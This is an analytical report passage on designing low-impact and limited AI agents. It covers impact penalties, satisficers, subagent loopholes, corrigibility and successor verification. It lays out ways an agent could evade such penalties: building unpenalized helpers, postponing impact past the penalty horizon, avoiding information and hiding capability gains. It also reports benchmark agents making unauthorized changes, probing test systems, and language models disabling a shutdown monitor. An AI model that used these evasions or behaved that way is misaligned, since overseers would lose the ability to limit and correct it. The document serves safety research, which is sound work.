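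A comment on Stuart Armstrong's post *The mathematics of reduced impact* gives a smaller example. An oracle answers "yes" to a question about a computer program. The answer makes someone sneeze, and the sneeze happens to prevent a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The oracle realizes this, breaks out of its box, and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane. This is another case of offsetting, in which the AI undoes an accident that nobody else would have noticed.

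### Counting only foreseeable effects

Armstrong's reply relies on coarse measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, and on counting only the changes the AI can predict. The AI must estimate the probability of an event both if it runs and if it doesn't before subtracting one from the other.

Suppose a hurricane has a 10% chance of hitting Florida this year. The AI can predict that running will change the weather, but not how, so it estimates a 10% chance whether or not it runs, and the difference is zero. If it instead estimated the chance that a hurricane hits Florida in one case but not the other, it would get 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, assuming the weather in the two cases is independent. Armstrong's method of estimating each probability before comparing them therefore avoids penalizing the AI for chaotic effects it can't control. Deliberately steering a hurricane would still be penalized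 because it changes the probability.

Christiano defended this reasoning in the discussion of the post. He compared a hurricane to the combined result of a million small events, any one of which could reverse the outcome. If any event other than the sneeze is a fair coin toss, the chance of a hurricane remains 50% whatever the AI does about the sneeze.

Armstrong also answered the worry about freezing the world. Since the task score is bounded, a large enough penalty always makes the AI prefer to stay idle. The designers therefore need a measure that reliably penalizes world-controlling machinery that heavily, but penalizes some useful plans far less. Armstrong would use the largest deviation at any moment, so that an AI couldn't avoid the penalty by seizing everything first and then restoring the measurements to their expected values.

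These replies deal with the sneeze, but some effects are enormous and predictable. In another commenter's example, the oracle's answer about the program amounts to a proof of a theorem, the theorem leads to new physics, and the physics leads to a new source of energy. A clever enough oracle could foresee all this. Armstrong expects an AI in such a position to refuse to act, which is safe but doesn't help people who need the answer.

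An AI that doesn't look ahead poses the opposite difficulty. Armstrong and Levinstein note that their approach is easier when the AI predicts poorly, because the two probabilities are then likely to be closer together. Yudkowsky finds this worrying and asks whether an AI could release poison as long as it didn't know who would get hurt. A good set of measurements would cover that case, because even if the AI can't identify any of the victims, it can predict that hospital admissions will rise.

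Effects that could go either way are harder to cover. Suppose a village has a 50% chance of flooding this spring, and the warehouse AI is considering diverting a river to cool its machines. Depending on the rock under the valley, the diversion would either raise the chance of a flood to 90% or lower it to 10%. The AI thinks these are equally likely, so its estimate with the diversion is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

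That is the same as without the diversion, so there is no penalty. But the AI has a reason not to survey the rock first, because whatever the result, it would find a difference of 0.4 and have to accept a penalty or give up the diversion.

Averaging before subtracting, the step that handles chaos, causes this problem because it lets good and bad possibilities cancel. Designers want them to cancel when nobody could find out more, as with the sneeze, but not when the AI could have checked. To build this distinction into the penalty, they would have to specify how much they expect the AI to investigate before each action.

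### Waiting until the penalty lapses

Christiano suggested a version that avoids most of these complications by penalizing only effects outside a sealed box during the next hour. After thirty minutes, people destroy everything in the box except the AI's answer, and they read the answer after an hour, when the penalty no longer applies. The penalty gives the AI a reason to stay in the box for that hour, which a deadline alone wouldn't. Christiano acknowledged that the AI could send out machines that hide for an hour before taking over the world, though he thought it would be hard to do this without some predictable effect in the meantime.

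Any agent whose goal extends further into the future than its penalty has a similar opportunity. Suppose the warehouse AI has to keep shipping orders for a month, but its penalty covers only the effects of each action over the following 24 hours. If it signs a contract today that will give it control of the grid in two days, it incurs no penalty, now or later. For the same reason, a stepwise comparison can miss a vase that breaks some time after the agent puts it on the belt.

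The penalty should therefore cover at least as long a period as the goal. It then depends on longer forecasts, which are less reliable and give the AI more room to remain ignorant of effects that would be penalized.

Even a long horizon may not be enough. Attainable utility preservation penalizes an agent for actions that change how well it could pursue other goals, as gaining power usually does. Suppose an agent needs 100 steps to seize control of its surroundings, and that this would be the best way to begin on almost any goal. It builds a device that, for the next 100 steps, adds one step of delay whenever the agent does anything other than wait. Each step of the plan then brings control one step closer but adds one step of delay, so the agent remains exactly as far from control as if it had waited. Because the penalty compares acting with waiting, the agent receives none. After finishing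 the plan, it only has to wait for the delays to pass.

Building the device might itself incur a penalty, because it changes what the agent can do. But the agent would incur that penalty only once and could then take a hundred steps without any. The designers would have to make the single penalty large enough to deter the agent from building the device.

### How capable the agent has to be

Only an extraordinarily capable agent could steer hurricanes or hold galaxies in place, so those examples have little bearing on near-term systems. Seizing a power grid takes less ability, though still a great deal. Saturation depends on the agent's understanding rather than its abilities, and becomes more likely as the agent understands physics better. An agent only has to know when the penalty ends and plan beyond that point to postpone its impact. Careless damage requires no special ability, and an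 agent that predicts badly may cause more of it.

Current agents sometimes make small changes that nobody asked for. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The agent made at least one change that the user hadn't authorized in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. For example, an agent might reply to a customer about an outage, as requested, but also comment on an internal ticket.

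Much of this came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked before acting. On clear requests, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change. The benchmark counts breaches of permission, not harm, so many of these changes may have been trivial. Unauthorized changes were about twice as common when the task involved linked items, such as a recurring meeting or records in several tools, as when it involved a relatively isolated item or outside recipients. This is consistent with effects spreading more easily through connections, although the study didn't establish that the connections were the cause.

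These agents were overdoing a job, which is more like tipping coolant into a river than seizing a grid. *ClawsBench* (2026) found behaviour closer to seizing a grid. Agents doing simulated office work probed the system running the test, listing its settings and trying to get into its databases. How often they did so depended heavily on the software through which the model acted, and GPT-5.4 made 59 times as many attempts in one set-up as in another.

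## Whether a limited agent builds unlimited successors

An agent that stays within its limits might create a successor that doesn't, either by rewriting its own program or by building a second agent to do the work. The limits then have to hold for the successor too, and the first agent may have no reason to pass them on.

### Satisficers that turn into maximizers

Stuart Armstrong gave an early argument of this kind in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). A satisficer that can modify itself has an easy way to reach its threshold, which is to become a maximizer. If U is the number of paperclips, then

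E[U | there is an agent maximizing U] ≥ E[U | there is an agent satisficing U].

This holds because a maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected U, whereas a satisficer sometimes makes a different one. It could fail if other agents punished maximizers for being maximizers. A satisficer with a long and complicated plan could therefore turn itself into a maximizer to carry it out. Armstrong concludes that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless someone has programmed them extremely well not to become maximizers.

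Saying that a satisficer "wants" to become a maximizer overstates what the inequality shows. Becoming a maximizer is one acceptable option among others, and a satisficer that already expects to reach its threshold has no need to change. But a reader of the post found a case in which changing is the only acceptable option.

Sally the Satisficer is on a game show and wants an expected total of at least 9 paperclips. The host tosses a coin. If Sally loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. Sally knows that she will take the 9, because they meet her target. Before the toss, her expected totals are

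- ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5 if she stays a satisficer
- ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9 if she becomes a maximizer.

Only the second meets her target, so she rewrites herself. Even if she chose at random between the 9 and the 10, she would expect only 8.75 as a satisficer.

The example depends on Sally judging one decision at a time. If she chose a complete strategy before the show, she would choose one that turns down the 9, and she could follow it without rewriting anything. She would act like a maximizer on this show, but on a show where several strategies met her target, she could pick any of them. The broomstick with the 95% rule chooses among whole policies, so it doesn't need to rewrite anything either. It may still choose a policy that includes building a maximizer, because the rule doesn't penalize that.

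### Putting the limit inside the goal

Other readers thought Armstrong had described satisficers unfairly. His satisficer's utility goes up with every extra paperclip, and the threshold is a separate rule that constrains the agent. One reader compared this agent to a man who wants as much money as possible and can suspend the law whenever he likes. If the utility function itself includes the cutoff, Sally's motive disappears. Let n be the number of paperclips she wins.

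| Sally's score | Expected score if she stays as she is | Expected score if she becomes a paperclip maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| n | 8.5 | 9 |
| n, capped at 9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 9, minus the distance between n and 9 | 8.5 | 8 |

With the cap, she gains nothing by changing. With a penalty for excess, she does worse.

Armstrong replied that an agent with either of these scores is already a maximizer, just of a different utility function. The two sides eventually agreed that they had been using "satisficer" to mean different things. Putting the cutoff in the utility function also brings back the endless checking that a threshold in the decision rule was meant to prevent.

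Another objection was that an agent with several targets can't safely become a maximizer of one, because it might ruin its chances of meeting the others. Armstrong proposed combining the targets. If the agent needs U₁ to reach N₁ and U₂ to reach N₂, it can maximize the smaller of U₁ − N₁ and U₂ − N₂. The objector thought an agent with hundreds of targets would find it hard to meet them all while badly neglecting anything else people care about. That may be true, but someone would have to supply all those targets.

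Another reader thought the main danger was a satisficer building a maximizer to gather resources for it. The satisficer might get its nine paperclips and stop, while the maximizer carried on. This worry applies to most of the limited goals in this report, because the agent doesn't have to change itself. Suppose an agent cares only whether there is a paperclip in the room at noon. A helper that stops at noon and one that never stops are equally good to it, so the agent won't program the helper to stop if doing so takes any effort.

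### Agents with an upper limit as well

In *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong describes an agent that has a reason not to become a maximizer. It tries to keep the expected value of U between a lower bound q and an upper bound r. Becoming a U-maximizer might push the expected value above r, so the agent generally won't do it.

Suppose the agent will see two numbers, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its score will be whichever it picks. Picking at random gives an expected score of 1/2, and always picking the larger gives 2/3. An agent whose bounds lie just either side of 2/3 therefore has to act like a maximizer. With other bounds, it may do something much odder, such as picking the larger number if both are above 1/2 and otherwise picking at random. The expected score is then

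¼ × 5/6 + ½ × ½ + ¼ × ¼ = 25/48.

(Armstrong's post has 19/48, because of a slip in the first term.) No natural utility function would recommend this policy.

*Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017) explains why the upper bound matters. An agent with an upper bound can lose by raising the expected value of U, whereas a satisficer never can, so maximizing is always compatible with satisficing.

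Agents that keep an expected value between two bounds are not very reassuring. Suppose three prizes are worth 0, 5 and 10, a host will remove one at random, and the agent wants an expected value between 4 and 6. It could commit to taking 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0. These preferences are circular, but they give an average of exactly 5. Such an agent may also avoid information. If it needs to stay between 40% and 60% confident of something, and a video would settle the question, it has a reason not to watch. Armstrong says in the comments that the design is highly unstable and that the agent will usually modify itself into something else.

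The upper bound also doesn't rule out extreme plans, because the agent, like SatisfIA's, can randomize between an extreme plan and a useless one to get the right average. For example, it could build a maximizer and switch it on with a small probability. It would use a higher probability for a less capable maximizer.

### A helper that the penalty misses

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) looks like a better defence, but it fails in a gridworld that Armstrong describes in an *Appendix* (2020) to a series of posts on impact penalties. AUP penalizes an agent for becoming more able to do other tasks, and a powerful assistant would normally make it more able.

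A robot in a very long corridor gets a reward when any robot stands on a blue button at the far end. The corridor has an alcove with a teleporter every three squares. A robot that enters one can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful. AUP's auxiliary task is to stand on a red button that a robot can reach only by teleporting. With a discount of 0.9 per turn, this task is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 to a robot two moves from a teleporter and 0.9² = 0.81 to a robot one move away. AUP penalizes changes in this value, so moving nearer to a teleporter or further from it incurs a penalty.

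The robot starts two moves from a teleporter. If the penalty is heavy enough, the robot zigzags along the corridor to the blue button, always staying two moves from the nearest teleporter. So far, the penalty has worked as intended.

Suppose the robot can build a second robot, a helper, from parts nearby. It stays two moves from a teleporter while it works, so its own best route to the red button doesn't change and it incurs no penalty. Once the helper is running, the first robot does nothing for the rest of the episode. Its penalty stays at zero because AUP compares each action with doing nothing. The helper walks into the nearest teleporter and jumps to the blue button. (If the first robot has to be there in person, the helper can carry it.) This plan is worthwhile as long as building the helper is at least three turns quicker than walking.

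A fuller version, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), covers the moment the robot switches the helper on. An active helper might immediately affect what the robot could do, which would incur a penalty, so the robot builds the helper without legs, programs it to wait two turns and then do whatever it likes, and attaches the legs last. More generally, the first agent can program its helper so that, if the first agent attempts the auxiliary task, the helper assists or obstructs it just enough to avoid the penalty. When the helper sees that the first agent isn't attempting that task, the helper is free to act.

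### Who counts as an agent

AUP misses the helper because it measures what the robot itself could do if it devoted itself to the auxiliary task. The helper's abilities count only to the extent that the robot could use them. If the robot could shout "go to the red button" and the helper would obey, the robot could reach the button through the helper and the penalty would apply. The robot therefore does better by giving up control over the helper, which its designers would very much want to avoid.

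The obvious remedy is to measure the helper's abilities too, but the designers would then have to define "helper". In Armstrong's example, the robot sends a boulder rolling past the red button. It makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south, because its momentum determines where it goes. But a helper's program determines where it goes just as strictly, so the designers would need a principled reason to count programmed robots as helpers and exclude boulders.

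A commenter raises the related case of a couple whose son breaks a vase. Whether the parents are responsible depends on the son's age and many other factors, none of which appear in a short formula for impact.

The agent can also avoid the penalty without a helper. A robot that disabled its own ability to turn could walk straight past the red button without a penalty, because it could no longer turn aside to press the button. Any penalty based on what an agent could do in future gives the agent a reason to restrict its future actions in ways that lower the penalty. In Armstrong's most extreme example, the agent shuts itself inside a helper that promises to obey it in circumstances that will never arise. The helper is in effect the same agent with fewer restrictions.

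### How the other penalties compare

All the main penalties have this problem with a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing for one step, because an agent that does nothing always matches that baseline. The penalties differ when the baseline is a world where the agent has never acted.

| Penalty | Effect of a helper, if the baseline runs from the start |
|---|---|
| Armstrong and Levinstein's list of readings | The penalty still works |
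| Relative reachability | The penalty still works |
| AUP | The limit on losing abilities still works, but the limit on gaining them mostly fails |

The penalty depends on a list of readings, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, none of which is about an agent. An agent may incur no penalty for building a helper, but if the helper changes the readings, the penalty is the same as if the first agent had changed them.

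For the other two, let P₁ be how much better the first agent could do at some task than in the baseline, and P₂ how much better the two agents could do together. Two cooperating agents can do at least as well as one, so P₂ ≥ P₁. Relative reachability penalizes only losses. If P₁ isn't far below zero, P₂ isn't either, so penalizing the first agent's losses also limits the pair's losses. Penalizing the first agent's gains doesn't limit the pair's gains, because P₁ can be zero while P₂ is enormous.

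AUP still has some influence over what the helper does. If the helper were about to stand on the red button, the first robot could earn the auxiliary reward by waiting, which AUP would measure as an increase in its abilities. So the pair still has a reason not to press the red button, although it can gain the power to do so. This is a serious loss, because the penalty's main attraction was that it limited power.

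Changing the baseline therefore only partly solves the problem. The baseline that runs from the start also encourages offsetting, such as putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Relative reachability still works after the change, but it never discouraged an agent from disabling its off-switch.

### Penalizing progress towards the agent's own goal

In a comment on the *Appendix*, Alex Turner, one of AUP's inventors, called this the main open problem for impact measures and promised partial solutions. Turner's main reply was to drop the auxiliary tasks and penalize an agent for becoming more able to achieve its *own* goal, since agents usually seek power to help them achieve their own goals. A helper can limit the first agent's ability at some unrelated task while pursuing that agent's real goal, but it's harder to see how the helper could limit the agent's ability to achieve the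 real goal without undermining the goal it was built to pursue.

Let V be the most reward the agent could expect from a given state if it pursued its goal without any penalty, and let Q(s, ∅) be the most it could expect if it first waited for one step. The penalty for action a in state s is

λ × max(E[V after a] − E[V after waiting], 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅)).

Dividing by how much the agent loses by waiting keeps the penalty from vanishing when each step improves the agent's prospects only slightly. In a gridworld with an off-switch, the agent disabled the switch under this penalty only if λ was 0.125 or less, but under a simple version of AUP it did so for any λ up to 1.

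The new penalty can be tested in the teleporter world, where the robot's own goal is the blue button and the quickest way there is by teleporter. With a discount of 0.9, each step towards a teleporter incurs a penalty of λ/0.9, or about 1.1λ, so a large λ deters the robot from approaching one. Zigzagging along the corridor incurs almost no penalty. The new penalty therefore produces the intended behaviour in a robot that works alone, without needing a red button.

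The reply doesn't stop the robot from building a helper, though. The robot could already reach the blue button in three turns by using the teleporter. A helper that starts two moves from a teleporter would also take three turns, so building it never increases V and the robot incurs no penalty. The robot then waits while the helper does what the penalty deterred the robot from doing. The reply limits increases in what the agent could achieve, but here the robot could achieve its goal from the start, and only the penalty kept it from doing so.

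Even if a helper would make the agent more capable, the agent may be able to hide the improvement. Suppose the helper takes ten turns to build and five more to earn the reward. The agent programs it to wait one turn if finished on time, but to start immediately if finished a turn late. The reward arrives on turn 16 in both cases. At each stage, continuing the work is no better than pausing for a turn, so there is no increase to penalize.

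Turner's formula blocks the simplest version of this trick. If the agent loses nothing by waiting and no other action is better, the denominator is zero and the agent has to wait, which uses up the spare turn. The trick works only if some slightly better action is always available and the agent passes it up. That wouldn't be unusual in a complicated world, but this requirement makes the loophole narrower than the one in the teleporter world.

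### Two agents that excuse each other

Yudkowsky's article *Low impact* describes another case that Armstrong discovered. Suppose two AIs share the job of painting all the cars pink, and either would do the whole job if the other stopped. The first AI compares the actual world with one in which it did nothing, where the cars would still be pink because the second AI would have painted them. The first AI therefore counts its impact as almost zero, and the second AI does the same. Neither AI counts the job's side effects, even if they are terrible.

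A single AI could bring this situation about by building a backup while doing one job. The two AIs together then do only what the first would have done alone, so the backup doesn't seem to be a side effect. From the next job onwards, each can treat its own impact as zero because the other is there.

Designers could tell the AI to include a backup's effect on later jobs. But then it has a reason to plan its impact across jobs, for example by controlling the weather or by influencing its programmers to give it jobs with less impact.

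Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist. If the first AI calculates its impact as though the second were switched off, its baseline is a world of unpainted cars, and its impact counts in full. They describe this as a patch for one problem and don't guarantee that there are no others. This approach also requires the designers to specify which other agents the AI should ignore. They could list the ones they built, but to cover a backup that the AI might build later, they would again need a general definition of an agent. If a thousand AIs each had an impact just under the limit, ignoring one another wouldn't reduce their total impact.

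### Limits under self-modification

Omohundro argued that an agent will usually protect its goal from changes, because a future version with a different goal would do less to achieve the present one. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalize this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and judges the future by its current utility function. An agent that judged the future by its future utility function could score highly by giving itself a very easy goal.

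"Harmless" here means that the agent has no reason to abandon its goal. It doesn't mean that the goal is safe, or that the agent would give the same goal to a helper. The result also assumes that the agent reasons well. An agent that misjudges the effects of a change could drift from its original goal by accident.

This suggests that a limit is more stable if it is part of the utility function. An agent that cares only about one room has no reason to start caring about the street. *Low impact* makes the same distinction. Apart from the case of the two AIs, it reports no obvious problem if low impact is part of what the agent values, but it describes stability as much more of a concern if low impact comes from the way the agent searches for plans. Satisficing and quantilizing are limits of this second kind. A quantilizer has some protection, since the 1/q bound also covers the action of building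 a maximizer. But this protection is weak if the base distribution comes from AI researchers, because they try to build powerful agents.

Impact penalties fall somewhere in between. In Armstrong and Levinstein's design, the AI calculates the penalty with its own methods for estimating probabilities, so changing those methods could change the penalty. They suggest that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its future versions were too, but don't find this argument fully reassuring. A programmer might carelessly define the penalty as the output of a particular piece of hardware, which the AI could then alter. Even a change to how the AI processes its inputs might affect the penalty.

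### Requiring successors to keep the limits

Designers could also tell the agent directly what kinds of successor it may create. Since 2015, research on corrigibility, meaning an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, has included the requirement that an agent build successors only if they also obey commands to shut down. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) constructs agents that provably meet this and the other usual requirements, but also gives a case in which such an agent is less corrigible than people would like.

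Nayebi treats creating another agent as an explicit action and requires the new agent to inherit all five of the original's ranked aims word for word. The successor therefore has the same limits by construction. This requirement offers no protection if somebody later overwrites those aims, or if the agent creates a successor by some means other than the explicit action.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) first lets an agent refuse changes to its goal without penalty, so that it has no reason to take elaborate steps to prevent them. The agent's reward for an action is then the value the action would have had if the agent had refused all changes, plus a small bonus if it accepts them. Suppose an agent could earn 10 by walking straight to its target and refusing to be shut down, or 8 by first making a detour to disable the shutdown signal. Under the new rewards, walking straight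 there and accepting shutdown earns slightly more than 10, so the agent does that. The agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so an action that tampers with its goal comes too late to affect the reward.

To cover successors, Hudson adds a penalty for creating an agent that lacks the same property, and makes the penalty larger than anything the original agent could gain by creating one. The proof assumes that the designers already know which actions create such agents. Hudson does not define these actions in general, but suggests that, for now, designers could count any action that trains a neural network on a goal without this property. This rule would cover a conventional training run but would miss the boulder example.

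The experiments tested single agents. In one, language models had to pass impossible coding tests while a monitor watched for cheating and could shut them down. When Hudson told the models they could disable the monitor, they did so 73.4% of the time. That fell to 1.0% when Hudson also gave them the transformed goal in the prompt. This is encouraging evidence that models with the transformed goal would accept correction, but the models had no opportunity to build successors.

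### Checking a successor before switching it on

Someone could instead inspect each proposed successor and reject any that lacked the limits. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no automatic check can do this perfectly for all programs. Their check is a gate, a procedure that always finishes and either accepts or rejects a proposed update. It is meant to accept every real improvement and nothing else.

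Suppose a program scores 1 if it prints 1 and scores 0 otherwise, and the current program prints 0. Someone proposes a replacement that contains a copy of the gate and works as follows:

1. It runs the gate on itself.
2. If the gate accepts it, it prints 0.
3. If the gate rejects it, it prints 1.

The gate must judge this program wrongly, because the program is an improvement exactly when the gate rejects it. Moser and colleagues show that letting the gate make random choices doesn't help, even if it may be wrong up to a third of the time. Requiring only one improvement from a list of proposals that contains some doesn't help either.

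The same problem arises for safety properties. According to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), no algorithm can determine, for every program known to have such a property, whether the program will keep it after its next modification. The paper concludes that lasting, verifiable safety is incompatible with unrestricted self-modification. Nayebi's proof for corrigibility uses an agent that misbehaves only if an arbitrary computer program eventually stops. Predicting whether the agent will ever misbehave then requires predicting whether the program will stop, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can do that.

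These theorems concern methods that have to give the right answer for *every* program, so they don't rule out a gate that avoids accepting bad updates by also rejecting some good ones. Such a gate could accept only successors that come with a proof that they keep the limits, or only exact copies of the original goal and decision rule. The agent would then have to do without many useful improvements, which a developer in a hurry might not accept.

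Another option is to check a successor's behaviour over a limited period. Nayebi shows that this can be done in a reasonable amount of computing time, although a check that relies on random samples can miss a very rare failure, and any such check misses failures that occur after the period ends. Moser and colleagues find that a gate can work perfectly if it tests a fixed number of proposals and runs each for a fixed time, but it then measures improvement only within that time. They construct a series of updates in which the measured score rises at every step while the true score falls. An agent could similarly become slightly better at the tests and slightly less limited with each new version.

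Copying the limit exactly can also fail when the successor is more intelligent. *Embedded Agency* points out that such a successor will have to act in situations its predecessor couldn't understand. For example, a crude impact penalty that restrained a simple AI might saturate once its successor understood more physics, and it would then no longer restrain the successor, even though it had been copied word for word.

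## Whether a limited objective is easier to specify and still useful

Designers have a reason to work on these loopholes instead of giving up on limits. Coherent extrapolated volition requires an AI to work out everything people value, while "do the job and change as little else as possible" seems to require much less. But a limit only helps if designers can state it without describing most of human morality, and if an AI that obeys it can still do something useful.

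### A cure that people notice

Suppose people ask an AI to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. If it succeeds, patients will feel better and the world's death rate will fall. These changes are enormous, but they are what people want. By "low impact," people mean that the cure shouldn't do something like replicate and consume the biosphere, so a good penalty would forbid that while still allowing patients to recover.

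Exempting everything that follows from the completed task would also exempt the replication. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, suggest a more careful exemption based on a causal graph. The agent would have to leave alone anything downstream of its goal, but it could reverse its other effects. A robot that had rescued a vase from a conveyor belt couldn't put it back, because the vase's survival is downstream of the rescue. A robot on its way to the shop could still close the front door behind it. This would solve the offsetting problem for tasks with a definite end, if somebody could draw the graph. It wouldn't help with the cure, because recovery and replication are both downstream of the goal.

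Yudkowsky considers a neutral test based on how typical an effect is. Most ways of painting a car pink lead people to see a pink car, and very few fill the world with self-copying paint. Designers could permit only the effects common to most ways of doing a job. Yudkowsky worries about jobs like shutting down a nuclear plant, where people want as little radioactivity as possible, not the amount that a typical shutdown releases. A rule that permitted typical effects without requiring them would avoid this problem, but it would still need a method for counting the "ways" of doing a job, and Yudkowsky leaves open whether a rigorous one exists.

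### The bucket by the pool

*Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019) gives a simpler case. A robot has to cross a shallow pool, and if it takes the fastest route, it will kick a bucket of water into the pool. The bucket's water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. If people just want a bucket of water, the robot can refill it from the pool. If somebody balanced the salts for an industrial process, restoring them is hard. If the water is from the last bath that somebody's husband took before he died, the robot can never put it back. The physical events are the same in all three cases, so a measure that ignores what people care about can't distinguish them.

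The robot can't simply leave every bucket alone. Almost every action is irreversible in some way that somebody could care about, so a robot that avoided all such actions could do almost nothing.

One commenter suggested using the cost of replacing something as a proxy for its value. If the salt mixture is expensive to recreate, losing it sets back many possible goals, and attainable utility preservation would penalize that without any information about people. This seems right for the industrial mixture, but the bathwater would be of no use for a randomly chosen goal. Turner replied that the measure doesn't need to tell the buckets apart, because its purpose is to stop an agent from taking power away from people, and little is lost if the agent avoids one bucket unnecessarily. Armstrong answered that some useful jobs require the robot to do the equivalent of kicking the bucket over.

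Victoria Krakovna, whose work on relative reachability was an early attempt at a neutral measure, said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that an impact measure probably can't be both value-free and useful, a point she credited to Rohin Shah. The claim is plausible because the same event can matter very differently depending on what people value. A society might prize human superiority at board games above almost everything else. A program that beat the world champion at Go would be a catastrophe for that society, though it is a harmless achievement in ours. A value-free measure would have to assign the program the same impact in both societies.

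Krakovna doesn't think this defeats the approach, and describes it as "minimalistic value alignment". The measure only has to require less information about values than a full account would. In the comments on Armstrong's post, Krakovna describes two ways to include that information. The weight of the penalty can reflect how much the task matters, so that a robot on its way to put out a fire may kick the bucket of water. Weights on particular states or auxiliary goals can reflect how much the water matters. An AI might infer some of these weights from the way people have arranged the world.

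Armstrong agrees, and adds that people with very different values can still agree about what counts as a low impact. A monk and a stockbroker want different lives, for example, but neither wants the city flooded. An AI would need only the part of their values that determines which impacts count as low.

In the interview, Krakovna was less sure that learning this part would be easier than learning values in general. Even if it weren't, people might still find a separate term for side effects easier to inspect than a single reward function that mixed everything together.

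### Where values enter the penalty

Lindner and colleagues divide the design of an impact penalty into three choices: the baseline, the measure of how far the world has departed from it, and the penalty's weight. To illustrate the measure, they describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each tonne of waste.

Suppose one reaction makes 100 tonnes of product and 5 tonnes of toxic waste, while another makes 100 tonnes of product and 20 tonnes of oxygen. If each tonne of product earns 1 point and each tonne of by-product loses λ points, the scores are 100 − 5λ and 100 − 20λ. The AI chooses the toxic reaction when λ is between 0 and 20 and shuts the plant down when λ is higher, so no positive λ makes it choose the reaction that produces oxygen.

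A designer could fix this by counting a tonne of toxic waste as a hundred tonnes of oxygen. This requires knowing some chemistry and preferring not to poison people, but it doesn't require specifying all of human morality. But in the original example, the AI can discover reactions that nobody knew about, so the designer would also have to anticipate wastes that nobody has listed. The same penalty would discourage the AI from capturing carbon dioxide for free, since that is also a change. According to Lindner and colleagues, specifying which changes are good or bad is an unsolved problem.

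*Low impact* suggests that a short list of permitted effects might be enough. For the cancer cure, the designers could allow people to feel healthier, live longer and use more resources, and have the AI minimize all other effects. Alternatively, the AI could list a plan's effects in order of size and let its operators decide which ones are acceptable.

In the comments on *Low impact*, Christiano proposes an AI that learns to predict which changes people would call problematic and avoids those. Suppose it can learn which changes are big but not which are important. If 1% of big changes are important, it can still give each big change a 1% chance of being important. So it should do no worse than an AI with a neutral measure of impact, and any knowledge of people's values would help it do better.

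Yudkowsky objects that people have to check the uncertain cases. In his example, ten checkers can each do four detailed checks and forty quick ones a day, or 440 checks in all. If the AI ranks the catastrophic effect 1,000th on its list of effects to check, nobody will look at it. He also worries that a concept learned from examples will fail in some odd case once a smarter AI comes up with new kinds of plan. With an explicit definition, people could see in advance how the concept applies to those plans.

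Christiano also prefers a learned measure because learning has a better record than handwritten definitions and because low impact doesn't seem to have a clean definition. The bucket example supports his second reason. But a learned measure doesn't remove Yudkowsky's worry, because an AI that searches hard for plans with a low predicted penalty will tend to find plans that its predictor misjudges.

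### Turning down the penalty

Even with a good measure of impact, somebody has to choose μ, the weight of the penalty. The obvious method is to start with μ so high that the AI does nothing and then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI might do nothing through a million small reductions in μ and then do something dangerous after the next.

Suppose the AI has three options. Staying idle scores 0 on the task and has no impact. A useful plan scores 0.8 and has an impact of R. A dangerous plan scores 1 and has an impact of 10. The useful plan beats staying idle if μ is below 0.8/R, and the dangerous plan beats the useful one if μ is below 0.2/(10 − R).

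| Impact of the useful plan | AI stays idle | AI picks the useful plan | AI picks the dangerous plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | μ above 0.8 | μ between 0.022 and 0.8 | μ below 0.022 |
| 7 | μ above 0.114 | μ between 0.067 and 0.114 | μ below 0.067 |
| 8 | μ above 0.1 | never | μ below 0.1 |

If the designers start at μ = 1 and keep halving it, they find the safe range in the first row immediately. In the second row they skip it, because the AI is still idle at 0.125 and already dangerous at 0.0625. The third row has no safe range, because the dangerous plan earns as much per unit of impact as the useful one, so any μ low enough to make the useful plan worthwhile also makes the dangerous plan worthwhile.

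Designers could choose a safe step size if they knew enough about the plans. Suppose the useful plan scores u, out of a maximum of 1, and every dangerous plan has at least k times the useful plan's impact. The top of the safe range is then at least u(k − 1)/(1 − u) times the bottom. With u = 0.8 and k = 10, this is 36, so halving can't skip the range. With u = 0.5 and the same k, it is 9. A wide safe range therefore depends on a useful plan that does nearly the whole job with a small fraction of the dangerous plans' impact.

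The starting value matters too, and which values are safe depends on the units used to measure impact. If the designers divided every impact in the first row by 100, the safe range would run from about 2.2 to 80, and an AI that started at μ = 1 would pick the dangerous plan on its first run. Lindner and colleagues note that other common tuning methods can also miss the safe range. Overman and Bayati's method adjusts the weight automatically in response to observed harm, so it doesn't help if the first harm is a catastrophe.

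Armstrong and Levinstein worry more that every useful plan might have a high impact. People might report and discuss the mere fact that an AI had done something, and this might affect economic policy, philosophy and the future development of AI. A capable AI could predict some of these effects, which would put even its most modest useful plan in the bottom row of the table.

### Letting chosen effects through

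People can't list every harm in advance, but they usually have a much clearer idea of the benefit they want. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore propose keeping the general penalty and making an exception for that benefit.

The simplest exception is for the AI's output. Suppose the AI sends a message O, and a backup system sends a random message if the AI never starts. The penalty then compares the world where the AI sent O with the world where the backup happened to send the same thing:

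R = max |P(V = v | X, O) − P(V = v | ¬X, O)|.

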